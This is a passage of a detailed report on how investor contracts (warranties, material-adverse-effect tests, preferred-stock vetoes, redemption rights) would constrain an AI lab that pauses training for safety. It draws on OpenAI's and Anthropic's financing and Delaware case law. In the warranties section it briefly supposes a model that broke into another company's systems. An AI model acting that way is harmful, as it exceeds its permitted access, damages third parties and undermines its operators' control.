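Even when a payment date arrives or the company reaches a milestone, the investor can refuse to pay if another closing condition fails. Most of these conditions concern warranties, the factual statements a company makes about itself when it signs. Typically it states that it legally exists, owns its technology and has disclosed any serious lawsuits. In a staged investment the company repeats these statements at each closing, so the investor is protected if something has changed.

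Amazon's letter required a core group of warranties, called the fundamental representations, to be true in all material respects. The rest could be wrong, as long as the errors would not reasonably be expected to have a "Material Adverse Effect" on OpenAI. At each closing, OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer had to sign a certificate confirming that the warranties met these tests.

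A pause would not normally make a warranty untrue, since labs don't usually warrant that they are training a model, but the reason for the pause might. If OpenAI had halted a run because its model had broken into another company's systems, a statement that it faced no serious legal claims could have become false. The officer signing the certificate would have had to decide whether the incident mattered enough to disclose. Repeated warranties can therefore alert investors to the facts behind a pause, even when the investors still have to pay.

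A material adverse effect usually means serious and lasting harm to a company's business or finances. The definition that applied to Amazon's money is in OpenAI's purchase agreement with its investors, which Amazon didn't attach to its filing. Delaware law governs the letter, and the Delaware Court of Chancery, which handles most large US corporate disputes, would have heard any dispute about it.

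That court rarely excuses a buyer on this ground, and the party that wants to be excused has to prove the harm. In *IBP v. Tyson* (2001), it ordered Tyson Foods to complete its purchase of the meatpacker IBP despite a poor quarter, because only a long-term threat to IBP's earning power would have been enough. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), it let a buyer out of a deal on this ground for the first time. Akorn, a drug maker, had suffered a full year of collapsed earnings with no sign of recovery, and it also had pervasive problems with its regulatory data.

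Both cases concerned the purchase of a whole company, and a court might read an investment contract differently. A delay of weeks or months to one model would fall far short of the standard in those cases. A year without scaling probably would too, if existing models kept selling. An investor would have a better argument if a lab had stopped scaling for several years and its revenue was falling.

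These clauses also tend to exclude harm from changes in the law or from events that affect the whole industry. If a government ordered every lab to stop training, an investor would struggle to treat the losses as a material adverse effect. The exclusions would not protect a lab that paused alone, so they make a coordinated or compulsory pause safer for a lab's funding.

A promise to run the business as usual between signing and closing could be a bigger obstacle. In *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels* (2020), the owner of a group of hotels closed some of them and cut staff when the pandemic struck. The court found no material adverse effect under the contract, but it excused the buyer from closing because the owner had broken its promise to operate as usual, even though the owner may have had good reasons.

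A safety pause could also breach a promise to operate in the ordinary course of business, even if the board had excellent grounds for halting the lab's main research programme. Such promises are standard when one company buys another but less common in venture investments. Amazon's letter required OpenAI to have kept all its promises under the purchase agreement and a separate investment letter, neither of which is attached to the filing. To protect a lab's freedom to pause, lawyers could add a sentence to any ordinary-course promise stating that a safety decision by the board counts as ordinary business.

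Some of the conditions in Amazon's letter are entirely hidden. One condition required that there be no unresolved "Specified Event", a term the public version doesn't define. The surrounding clauses show that OpenAI had to report the start and end of such an event within two business days of its senior management finding out. Amazon's payment was deferred while the event lasted, but the commitment would lapse if the event began before a listing and was still unresolved a year after it. If a pause counted as a Specified Event, OpenAI would have had to wait for the money until the pause ended. The term may equally refer to something unrelated, such as a regulator's objection.

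Another hidden condition ended Amazon's commitment if either side validly terminated their joint collaboration agreement, under which OpenAI was to supply Amazon and its cloud customers with services based on its models. Halting training would not have stopped that supply, but withdrawing a model already in use might have, if OpenAI had no adequate replacement. An investor that is also a customer can therefore make its investment depend on continued supply of the product.

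### Waiver and refusal

Amazon could have waived any of its own conditions, as SoftBank could have in 2025. If a pause broke a condition, the investor might ask for something in return for a waiver, such as cheaper shares or a commitment to release the delayed model by a certain date. That commitment would give the investor something its original contract hadn't. A board with other sources of money could refuse.

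The position is different if every condition holds and the investor doesn't want to pay. OpenAI and Amazon agreed that a court could order specific performance, which means making a party do what the contract requires, and that neither would argue that compensation was enough. Amazon.com itself guaranteed the obligations of the subsidiary that signed. If OpenAI had paused and Amazon had refused to pay without a valid excuse, OpenAI could have asked a judge to make Amazon buy the shares.

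A claim for damages would have been worth less to OpenAI than an order to pay. The letter capped each side's liability at the unpaid part of the commitment, except for intentional fraud or wilful misconduct, and ruled out compensation for lost profits and other indirect losses. OpenAI therefore could not have recovered the value of a training run it had to cancel for lack of funds.

Courts can act quickly in such cases. The judge in the Tyson case ruled less than three months after Tyson tried to withdraw. A lab with a year's spending in the bank could afford to wait for a judgment, but one with little cash might still prefer to settle, particularly if the investor also runs the data centres it depends on.

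### SoftBank's own loans

An investor's finances can affect how it reacts to a pause as much as its contract does. SoftBank took out a $40 billion bridge loan (short-term debt meant to be replaced) to fund its investment in OpenAI, drew $30 billion and repaid that by 15 September. It paid OpenAI the last $10 billion with the proceeds of foreign bonds, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026).

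SoftBank also wanted to borrow against its OpenAI shares. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*, reports that the company first sought $10 billion in the spring, then cut the target to as little as $6 billion in May after several lenders said they could not value a stake in an unlisted company. In July it asked them again for $10 billion and offered a guarantee from SoftBank Group.

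SoftBank got the $10 billion without pledging its OpenAI stock. The loan is backed by cash collateral and the guarantee instead. But if the value of OpenAI's preferred shares falls far enough, SoftBank may still have to put up more collateral or repay early.

OpenAI's preferred stock has no daily market price, so its value would be most likely to change when the company sold new shares. If a pause were followed by a share sale at a lower valuation, SoftBank could therefore face a demand for cash and a large loss in its accounts. SoftBank valued its stake at $99.6 billion on 30 September, and had invested $54.6 billion by then. If OpenAI's value halved, SoftBank's paper loss would be larger than the amount it has borrowed under any single facility that Observer lists.

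The loan gives SoftBank a reason to oppose a pause but no contractual right to stop one. SoftBank could probably meet the lenders' demands. It reported a cash position of about $32 billion, by its own definition, which includes investments and unused credit. Its net debt was 15.9% of the value of its holdings, below its normal limit of 25%. SoftBank has paid its last instalment, so it can't withhold money under the 2026 agreement. Its financial strain would matter more if OpenAI sought new money after a pause, because SoftBank has taken part in OpenAI's two largest rounds and might then be unable to help.

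### Why investors pay in stages

Economists have studied staged investment mostly in young companies backed by venture capital. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, examined 794 such companies. Investors provided new money at shorter intervals when the companies belonged to industries with few physical assets, high market values relative to book values, and heavy research spending. Gompers argued that these companies are hard to judge from outside and leave little to sell if they fail. Paying in small amounts gives an investor regular chances to reassess the company and stop funding it.

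By this reasoning, an investor in an AI lab would watch a pause in research closely and want to understand it before the next payment, when the investor has a chance to reconsider.

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examines the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies. The contracts often tied money, votes and board seats to measurable performance, including non-financial goals. Investors often gained full control when a company did badly, while founders kept or regained more control when it did well.

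Unlike those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have no known terms that give investors control of the board after a missed milestone, though a miss may cost either lab money. The companies in both studies were also far smaller, and their investors did not usually sell them billions of dollars of computing. Amazon's capacity test for Anthropic makes little sense as a check on research and more sense as a way of matching Amazon's investment to Anthropic's use of its cloud.

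Paying on results can also encourage a company to exaggerate them. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, built a mathematical model of an entrepreneur whose investor can abandon the project after an early result. In the model, the entrepreneur gains from "window dressing", or making that result look better than it is, because the investor is then less likely to stop.

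They proposed giving the investor a security that can convert into shares. If the entrepreneur inflates the results, the investor becomes more likely to convert and take a larger part of the company, leaving the entrepreneur with less. OpenAI's preferred stock and Anthropic's former notes were convertible, which may have helped a little. The remedy weakens when conversion is almost certain, as it would be at a lab whose value had already multiplied several times.

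The form window dressing took at an AI lab would depend on the target. A lab chasing a revenue target might offer discounts to customers who signed before the deadline. One chasing a capacity target might accept chips it did not yet need, which would make later restraint more expensive. If the target were model capability, researchers could train a model to do well on the agreed test, or postpone a safety review until after the test. Cornelli and Yosha's model is theoretical, and there is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done any of this to collect a tranche.

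### What a missing instalment costs

Suppose a lab has $20 billion in cash, expects a $10 billion instalment, and spends $2 billion a month more than it earns. With the instalment, it can operate for 15 months. If the board pauses and the investor doesn't pay, it can operate for 10.

The pause may save money. If it cuts net spending to $1.5 billion a month, the $20 billion lasts 13.3 months, and the lab recovers two thirds of the lost time. To recover all of it, the lab would have to cut net spending by a third, to $1.33 billion a month, which would be hard if it had reserved its chips in advance. A delayed release might also raise net spending, because the lab would keep paying for computing while it sold less. At $2.5 billion a month, the cash would last eight months.

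The lab could look for another investor but might get a worse price. Suppose it had agreed to sell $20 billion of stock at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money, the same valuation as in SoftBank's 2025 deal. The buyer would get 20/280 of the company, or 7.1%. If the valuation halved to $130 billion after the pause, a replacement investor would get 20/150, or 13.3%, for the same $20 billion.

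The existing owners, including employees and any controlling nonprofit, would give up an extra 6.2% of the company, which would be worth about $17 billion if the company's value returned to $280 billion. A pause that frightens investors only temporarily could therefore be expensive if the lab has to sell stock before the price recovers. It would cost much less if the lab had enough cash to wait.

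An investor still committed to the old price would have the same motive to refuse payment as SoftBank would have had if OpenAI's value had collapsed in 2025. Its $20 billion would buy stock worth only about $10.7 billion (7.1% of $150 billion). If the investor already owned 10% of the lab and another buyer was ready to invest at the lower price, refusing would leave the investor about $8.4 billion better off, even after the other buyer diluted its stake.

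An existing stake would restrain the investor only if the refusal seriously damaged the lab. In this example, the refusal would have to reduce the lab's value by about another $96 billion before the investor lost more than it saved. This could happen if no other buyer came forward and the lab had to shut down. The investor therefore has the strongest incentive to refuse when the lab can find money elsewhere, which is also when a refusal does the least harm.

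OpenAI has already received all of Amazon's and SoftBank's 2026 money. The known amount it could still lose is smaller, up to $9 billion of its autumn round that it had yet to collect in early November. It may also be waiting for money from Nvidia. Its larger risk is in the next round, when no investor has to invest and a paused lab would have to find willing buyers and accept the price they offered.

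Anthropic has more money at stake in conditional instalments but needs it much less. Amazon, Google and AMD could still withhold about $27.5 billion in total, roughly a fifth of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June. Its listing has since raised far more than the conditional amount. The company also didn't need investors to pay its running costs in the second quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports an operating profit of nearly $1 billion for that quarter, though an operating loss of $693 million over the first half.

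Over a longer period, Anthropic's computing contracts constrain a pause more than its investors' conditions do. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, about one and a half times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. The conditional $27.5 billion would cover little more than three months of those costs. Google can withhold $10 billion if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, but Anthropic has to pay Google at least $114.5 billion for computing through 2033, even if it doesn't use the capacity.

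## Consent rights: what preferred stockholders can block

Consent rights are most likely to affect a pause when the lab runs short of money and has to sell shares. Many US venture deals start from the list of these rights in model contracts from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for US venture investors. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024) describes these contracts as industry standard, although lawyers change them a great deal from deal to deal.

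### The standard list

Section 3.3 of NVCA's model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, lists the actions that require preferred stockholders' consent. Under the September 2023 edition, the company may not take a listed action without the approval of an agreed share of the preferred stock, typically a majority. NVCA reissued its documents in October 2025, and a footnote in the new voting agreement still refers to the consent list in that section (NVCA, 2025).

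The investors' rights agreement can require approval from a director elected by the preferred holders for further actions. Earlier editions of NVCA's model agreement listed such actions, such as changing the company's main business and hiring or firing executives. The covenants in NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) have no such list, but investors can still negotiate one.

| Action that needs approval | Does a pause itself need it? | When a paused lab would need it |
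|---|---|---|
| Issuing shares that rank equal to or above existing preferred stock | No | In almost any rescue by professional investors |
| Borrowing above a set limit, or pledging assets | No | To borrow against chips or data centres |
| Merging, winding up, or selling or exclusively licensing substantially all assets | No, unless the lab closes for good | To accept a takeover |
| Changing the charter | No | To create new shares, or to add a safety rule |
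| Adopting an employee share plan, or buying back stock | No | To keep staff whose shares have lost value |
| Adopting the annual budget (2024 edition) | Possibly, if the pause requires a new budget | Every year |
| Changing the main business (earlier editions) | Possibly, if the pause has no end date | To move into other work |
| Hiring or firing executives (earlier editions) | Only if the board must replace someone to carry it out | To bring in new managers |

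The charter list covers only actions that the company carries out, so it doesn't cover a decision not to start a training run. According to NVCA's footnotes, earlier steps, such as a board vote, don't breach the provision. Directors can therefore negotiate and approve a rescue before asking the holders for consent.

The model charter requires consent for new senior shares separately from consent for charter changes. NVCA explains that, under Delaware law, creating a senior series generally doesn't count as a change that harms the existing series, so holders who want a veto need a clause that specifically covers new shares. An optional phrase extends the clause to promises to issue stock later, such as convertible notes.

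Preferred holders' veto over charter changes can also affect safety rules. One version covers only changes that harm their own rights, while the other covers any change. Under the broader version, the board would need their approval to write a power to pause into the charter, even though it could pause without that approval.

The debt clause can leave a lab some room to raise money if the parties choose to exclude equipment leases, bank credit or ordinary debts to suppliers. A lab that leased chips in its usual way might need no consent, while one that issued bonds secured on a data centre probably would. Customers who pay in advance for computing services are not buying stock and, in most cases, are not lending money, so a lab could seek money from them first. It could also license an existing model to several companies, because the sale clause covers only exclusive licences of substantially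 all its assets.

The annual budget gives investors a more direct say in a training pause. Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling* reports that the 2024 edition of the investors' rights agreement defined an approved annual budget as one that had passed a vote involving the preferred directors. The covenants in the October 2025 edition have no equivalent. Under a clause like the 2024 one, a board that halted training in March could probably keep the old budget and underspend it, but the following January it would need approval for a budget that planned no training.

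A clause on changing the main business is more likely to cover a long halt, because its usual wording also covers leaving a current line of business. A six-month pause would be hard to describe that way, but a lab that announced it would never train another frontier model and would rely on its existing ones might need the investor director's vote. If the director refused and the lab went ahead, it would be in breach, but a court would be more likely to award money than to order a company to do research it considered dangerous.

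A veto over dismissing executives matters if the chief executive opposes a pause in training. Directors can vote to stop a training run, but they depend on management to carry out the decision. If a dismissal required the approval of an investor's director, that director could protect a chief executive who was delaying the pause.

### Holders and directors vote under different duties

The same veto can belong to the preferred holders or to a director they elect, and the choice affects how useful the veto is to investors. *Venture Capital 2025* (Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that directors must act in what they believe is the best interest of the company and all its stockholders, even when one investor nominated them. Stockholders may generally vote in their own economic interest, a point for which NVCA's footnotes cite the Delaware case *In re Synthes* (2012). The footnotes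 also describe approval by a preferred director as a frequent compromise between a holder vote and an ordinary board vote.

The difference is larger at a PBC, whose directors must also weigh its public purpose. If the preferred director votes against a rescue that would keep a paused lab in business, only to force the lab to resume training, other stockholders could argue that the director put one investor ahead of the company. A preferred stockholder that cast the same vote would seldom face that claim unless it controlled the company.

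Investors negotiating with a safety-focused lab would do better to insist that preferred stockholders vote on new senior shares. A lab that wants freedom to pause would prefer to leave as many decisions as possible to a director.

### A $15 billion survival round

Suppose a private lab halts scaling for a year. Its revenue stalls, it still owes its cloud suppliers, and it needs $15 billion. That is less than a quarter of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in its Series H round of May 2026, which valued the company at $965 billion including the new money, according to Gunderson Dettmer (2026), the law firm for the four lead investors.

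In this invented example, a lab has one billion shares, 400 million of them preferred. Preferred holders paid $60 billion for their shares, an average of $150 each, and the most recent buyers paid $400 a share. A new investor offers $185 a share and insists on ranking ahead of everyone else. That price values the lab at $185 billion before the new money and $200 billion after it, and the investor gets about 81 million shares, or 7.5% of the company.

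The board first votes on the terms and the charter amendment that creates the new shares. Delaware law then requires a majority of the voting stock to approve the amendment. Under the model charter, the preferred holders must also approve it separately, because the new shares rank above theirs. If that approval requires a simple majority of the preferred stock, holders of 200 million shares can block the round.

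A much smaller group may be able to stop the rescue. Consent lists tend to grow as a company raises more money, and companies sometimes divide the votes among series so that the more valuable series have their own veto. Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* describes this pattern. If the most recent series in this example has 40 million shares and a separate vote, holders of 20 million of those shares, or 2% of the company, can stop the rescue. They also have the most to lose from a low-priced round because they paid $400 a share.

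The right of first offer in the 2025 model agreement lets each large investor buy new stock in proportion to its holding, and those who take their full share may also buy what others leave. An investor with 10% of the company could claim $1.5 billion of the round. The lab then has an agreed period of 90 to 120 days to sell the rest, at no lower price and on terms no better for the buyers. Optional wording lets the company sell first and make the offer to its investors within 30 days of the sale, which would suit a lab running out of cash.

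Holders often waive the right, but NVCA notes that it gives them a negotiating position. A specified majority can waive it for everyone. Another optional clause stops large investors from doing this and then buying the new stock themselves, unless they let the others buy in proportion.

The holders' simplest demands would be financial, such as having the new stock rank equal to theirs or receiving more shares as compensation. They could also demand a board seat, a veto over future budgets or a new chief executive. The demand that bears most directly on safety is a date for resuming training, perhaps enforced by paying the $15 billion in tranches. The new investor could ask for a "pay-to-play" clause, like the sample in NVCA's charter, which turns some or all of an existing holder's preferred stock into common stock if the holder doesn't invest in a later round. Holders who stayed out would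 then lose their vetoes.

The credibility of a refusal depends on what the holder expects the board to do next. Suppose a holder with 100 million shares, bought at the average price, has the deciding vote. If it approves the round, its stake is worth $18.5 billion. If it refuses and the board then resumes scaling, suppose new investors would pay $300 a share. The stake would be worth $30 billion. If it refuses and the board still won't resume scaling, suppose the lab fails and a rival buys it for $40 billion. The preferred holders would split that sum in proportion to what they paid, and this holder would get $10 billion.

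Let *p* be the chance that the board gives in. Refusing is better for the holder when 30*p* + 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 18.5, which means *p* is above 42.5%. An investor who thinks the directors will keep the pause regardless should therefore approve the rescue, perhaps after asking for better financial terms.

A liquidation preference makes refusal less risky by protecting investors' money if the lab fails, so they need less conviction to refuse. If a rival would pay $100 billion for the failed lab, the preferred holders would recover their full $60 billion, including this holder's $15 billion. This holder would then gain from refusing whenever *p* was above about 23%.

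A board can lower *p* by arranging other funding before it needs a vote, or by making a public commitment it could not easily drop. It would also help if the people who elect the directors had no financial stake in the lab, as with Anthropic's trust.

### Why courts read the list narrowly

Delaware courts treat the special rights of preferred stock as contract terms. These rights must be clearly expressed, and judges will not presume one that the charter leaves out. Directors have a general power to run the company, and a veto is an exception to it. Other investors also rely on the charter's text when they buy shares, and they could not price vetoes that a court might later infer.

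In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Avatex planned to merge into a subsidiary it had created for the purpose, which would have converted its preferred stock into the subsidiary's common stock. The charter required two thirds of one series to approve any harmful amendment, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that those words gave the series a vote on the merger. Preferred holders had lost an earlier case about Warner Communications, where the charter lacked the phrase.

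*Benchmark v. Vague* (2002) arose when Juniper Financial, a credit card company, needed cash to survive. Its controlling investor, the Canadian bank CIBC, was willing to put in $50 million for new senior stock. Juniper carried out the deal by merging with its own subsidiary, and the merger rewrote Juniper's charter and cut the earlier investors' rights. Benchmark, a venture firm, held some of the earlier preferred stock and had a right to approve harmful changes to it. The Court of Chancery refused to stop the deal because Benchmark's clause didn't mention changes made by merger.

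NVCA drafted its current consent list with such cases in mind, and the list now covers action taken "directly or indirectly" by amendment, merger, reclassification and several other means. In *SBTS v. NRC Group* (2019), another case NVCA cites, the company put a new holding company above itself, and a merger converted the preferred stock into common stock of the new parent. The court found that the holders' protective provisions did not apply.

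Courts' narrow reading of these rights helps a board that pauses scaling. An investor who complained that a year-long pause had damaged its stock would have to identify a clause that the pause breached. The broadest candidate is a "no impairment" clause, which forbids a company to circumvent the charter by acting or failing to act. NVCA deliberately omits this clause from its model charter, warning that it invites lawsuits and that Delaware courts read it narrowly. Even if a lab's charter included one, a pause would breach it only if it circumvented a specific right.

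The reading helps a paused lab less when it needs money, because modern charters explicitly require consent for new senior shares. A lab that issued them without consent would also risk having a court cancel the sale. In *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2010), the Court of Chancery found that damages were an adequate remedy for notes issued in breach of a consent right, and declined to cancel the notes partly because doing so might have made the company insolvent. But some charters now state that an unapproved action is void from the start. Later decisions have declined to weigh the harm to each side when the parties had used such wording, although Delaware law gives corporations a procedure for ratifying defective acts. A rescuer's lawyers would probably insist on the holders' consent before the rescuer paid.

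### Contracts that bind the board in advance

Adding a consent right to the charter requires a stockholder vote, while a side letter or other private contract usually requires only board approval. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery cast doubt on such contracts in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*.

Before its 2014 listing, the investment bank Moelis signed an agreement that required its founder, Ken Moelis, to approve 18 kinds of action, covering most of what a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023, relying on Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which gives the board the power to manage the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise.

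The court first asked whether the agreement was an ordinary commercial contract or a way of governing the company. According to Kilpatrick Townsend, the court considered factors such as whether the other parties were insiders and whether the deal involved a real commercial exchange. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster found that the terms governed the company's internal affairs and resembled rights that would normally appear in a charter as part of preferred stock. He then found that they very substantially limited the directors' freedom of judgment, and he struck down the approval requirements.

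Under that test, Anthropic's agreement to buy computing from Amazon would be safe because it is a commercial exchange. A private agreement requiring the lab to get an investor's permission before changing its research plans would have been at risk. According to Baker Donelson, NVCA responded in April 2024 by making several of the company's covenants subject to the board's fiduciary duties and providing an optional charter clause on preferred directors' committee seats.

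Delaware's legislature responded by adding Section 122(18) to the corporation law, effective August 2024. It lets a company agree with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions, require someone's approval before it acts, or take specified actions. The board decides the minimum the company must receive in return. Supporters argued that venture investors and founders had relied on such contracts for decades. Dozens of corporate law professors opposed the change, arguing that it let boards sign away their central responsibility without a stockholder vote.

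The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on 20 January 2026 (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). It held that the fund had sued too late. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* explains that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so the agreement was at worst voidable, meaning a court could set it aside but a challenger could lose the right to sue by waiting. The time to sue began to run when Moelis signed in 2014. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) adds that the justices rejected the lower court's view that anyone could challenge the terms at any time.

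The justices ruled on neither the validity of the terms nor the substance of Section 122(18), according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). The section did not apply to the case because the legislature had not made it retroactive (Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*). For new contracts, though, the statute now resolves most of the question that the 2024 ruling raised.

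The third permission in Section 122(18) matters most for a pause because it allows a contract to oblige the company to act, which a charter veto cannot do. In principle, an investor could now pay a lab in return for a promise to train a larger model by a certain date. If the board then paused, the investor could sue for breach.

Such a promise would still have limits. According to the bill's official explanation, directors keep their fiduciary duties when they decide whether to sign, perform or break a contract. A board that discovered a serious danger could choose to break the promise, though the lab would probably owe damages. The statute also makes a contract term unenforceable to the extent it conflicts with the charter. An express power to pause in the lab's charter could therefore override a contrary promise in a later contract, if the charter wording was clear enough. The lab could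 add this power most easily before it had preferred holders whose consent it needed.

### Anthropic's preferred director

Before its listing, Anthropic had a seven-seat board. loops (2026) interprets the charter, as amended that September, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Common holders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the trust elected four directors (one seat was vacant), and holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. loops infers that she held the position the charter calls the Electing Preferred Director.

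Under the September charter, the preferred director had little power to block anything. A simple majority of the board could issue stock that the charter already authorised without her approval. If she had not approved certain share issues, such as shares for a new employee plan, the preferred holders received protection against dilution, which shifted more of the dilution to the other stockholders.

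An earlier version of the charter was stricter. For matters listed in an unpublished agreement, it required the approval of either 61% of the directors or the preferred director. The trust's directors would have fallen just short of 61%, with four of seven seats (57%) or three of five (60%), so they would have needed one more director to approve a listed matter.

The effect on a pause depends on the unpublished list. If it followed the usual pattern, with items such as debt and new shares, the trust's directors could have halted training by themselves but would have needed a vote from outside their group to raise emergency money. If it included the budget or a change of business, a long halt might also have needed that vote. Either Dario or Daniela Amodei could have cast it, so Razavi did not hold a veto alone.

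By October, loops had found no such rule in the charter, but thought the investors' rights agreement, which was not yet public, probably gave the preferred director some powers. Anthropic has since filed an investors' rights agreement, and Rijo's list of exhibits also includes a stockholders' agreement and a credit agreement. If the investors' rights agreement followed the NVCA model, its approval powers lapsed just before the listing.

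### Microsoft and OpenAI's restructuring

Microsoft is the clearest public example of an investor using a company's need for its approval as leverage. Its earlier contracts with OpenAI are private, so outsiders don't know whether it could veto the 2025 recapitalization as a whole or had only the ordinary right to refuse changes to its own claims.

Microsoft got valuable commercial terms in return for accepting a smaller percentage of OpenAI. In October 2025, the companies announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and that Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's technology would run until 2032, including for models developed after AGI. Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing business first. An independent panel would check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Such a claim had previously affected how long Microsoft's rights lasted.

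The larger purchase commitment adds to the fixed costs OpenAI would face during a pause. Microsoft is not known to have made any demand about training or releasing models.

That approval no longer provides leverage because OpenAI has completed the recapitalization. No list of consent rights held by Microsoft or any other investor in the new company, OpenAI Group, is publicly known. It would be unusual for preferred investors to put in tens of billions of dollars without getting any such rights, so OpenAI probably needs some of them to agree to its next private round. The OpenAI Foundation's power to choose the board doesn't remove that need, because the investors' vote is in addition to the board's.

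### What a listing ends

The charter's consent list normally applies only while a minimum number of preferred shares remain outstanding, so it ends once a public listing converts them into common stock. The preferred holders' separate right to elect a director usually ends for the same reason.

Under the model investors' rights agreement, the right of first offer and most of the company's covenants also terminate immediately before the offering closes, apart from a few that mainly concern directors' legal costs. Investors generally keep their registration rights. Automatic conversion often depends on a "Qualified IPO", a listing above an agreed price or size. A lab that had to list at a low price after a pause might fall short of the threshold, and would then need the preferred holders to agree to convert. Under an optional clause in NVCA's forms, a direct listing, in which stock starts trading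 without an underwritten sale, also triggers conversion.

Anthropic's listing presumably ended its preferred stock's rights. Anthropic described a share structure in which the founders' single share has 50.1% of the general vote, including on directors the trust does not elect. Holders of Class N stock can still vote where Delaware law requires it, chiefly when a charter amendment would harm their class's rights. They could use that vote to protect the terms of their shares, but not to oppose a pause or a new issue of Class A stock.

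Public stockholders have less power than preferred holders to block new fundraising. Nasdaq requires a stockholder vote before a company privately sells 20% or more of its stock below a minimum price. A $15 billion sale by Anthropic would be under 2% of its stock at its May 2026 valuation, so this rule wouldn't apply, and the founders could win a vote if there were one. Anthropic could therefore raise money it needed to survive through a routine share sale, as long as public investors wanted to buy, whereas a private lab would need its preferred holders' consent.

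Contractual rights can survive a public listing if the parties write them that way. Ken Moelis's agreement was designed to give him vetoes over a public company, and Section 122(18) now gives such agreements a statutory basis. Anthropic's stockholders' agreement could in principle do something similar, but it may just as well cover only voting or share transfers. Credit agreements commonly limit further borrowing and the pledging of assets, and lenders can still enforce those limits after the borrower goes public.

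OpenAI's preferred holders keep whatever consent rights they have until the company goes public. Any vetoes that came with xAI's preferred stock should have ended when xAI merged into SpaceX and SpaceX went public. Of the three companies, OpenAI is therefore the one where a pause could most plausibly lead the lab to negotiate with preferred holders over whether it may raise the money to continue the pause.

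## Redemption, repayment and price protection

A veto gives an investor power only when the lab needs its approval. Some investors also negotiate terms that let them get their money back, or that give them more shares if the lab later sells stock at a lower price. These terms could require a lab to return cash during a pause, or determine who bears the loss if its value falls.

### How a redemption works

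The NVCA model charter contains an optional redemption clause that shows the usual pattern. On or after an agreed date, often the fifth anniversary of the investment, a stated majority of the preferred holders can demand in writing that the company buy back the stock. The company does so in three annual instalments, starting within 60 days of the demand. The price is normally what the investors paid plus any unpaid dividends, though some investors also negotiate a fixed annual return.

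A pause would not trigger a redemption right, because the trigger is usually a date, but it could give investors a reason to use a right whose date had already passed. Suppose investors put $15 billion into a lab six years ago, and the lab now pauses with $20 billion in cash and net spending of $1 billion a month. Its cash would last 20 months. If the investors demanded redemption, the lab would pay $5 billion at once and have $3 billion left a year later, when the next $5 billion fell due.

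Few US venture investors have redemption rights. Surveys by law firms such as Cooley and Wilson Sonsini have found them in well under one in ten deals in recent years. A footnote to NVCA's model term sheet explains that investors seldom use them, although they offer a possible exit and some leverage. OpenAI's investors are not publicly known to have any, and Anthropic's listing would have ended any that came with its preferred stock.

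### Why a company short of cash seldom pays

Section 160 of Delaware's corporation law forbids a company to buy back stock when its capital is impaired or when the purchase would impair it. In practice, the company can spend only its surplus, which is the amount by which its net assets exceed the stated capital of its shares. Stated capital is usually tiny, so a lab with assets worth $50 billion and debts of $42 billion would have a surplus of almost $8 billion and could not lawfully spend $15 billion on buybacks.

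Directors don't have to take these values from the balance sheet. In *Klang v. Smith's Food & Drug Centers* (1997), a supermarket company bought back stock although its books showed a negative net worth, and the Delaware Supreme Court accepted the board's revaluation of the company's assets. This matters for AI labs because their accounts can be a poor guide to their value. According to figures that thezvi relays, Anthropic had an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion at the end of June, of which $113.2 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and related liabilities.

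Directors who wilfully or negligently approve an unlawful redemption can also be personally liable for the amount paid, for up to six years.

The leading case on the limits of redemption is *SV Investment Partners v. ThoughtWorks* (2010). SV Investment Partners, a private equity fund, paid $26.6 million in 2000 for nearly all of a series of preferred stock in ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy. The charter let holders demand that the company redeem the stock after five years, using "funds legally available". ThoughtWorks never went public as planned, and by 2010 the redemption price had grown to about $67 million with accumulated dividends and other amounts. The company had paid $4.1 million of that price, in small amounts that its board judged the company could afford.

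The fund argued that ThoughtWorks had to pay in full because the fund's expert estimated the company's surplus at between $68 million and $137 million. The Court of Chancery disagreed, holding that "funds legally available" meant money the company had or could readily obtain, and could spend without threatening its survival. A company with a valuable business can have a large surplus but very little cash. ThoughtWorks had looked for outside finance, but lenders had offered far less than the redemption price.

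The fund could overturn the board's judgment only by showing bad faith, unreliable methods, or a figure so far wrong that it amounted to fraud. It showed none of these, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 2011.

*Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN* (2017) was a dispute over redemptions that a company had paid. In 2008 the private equity firm Oak Hill invested $150 million in the preferred stock of ODN, an internet domain-name business, with a redemption right that opened in 2013. From 2011 ODN stopped pursuing growth, sold business lines and saved cash, and it then redeemed about $85 million of Oak Hill's stock. One founder's trust sued, arguing that the directors had shrunk the company to pay its controlling investor.

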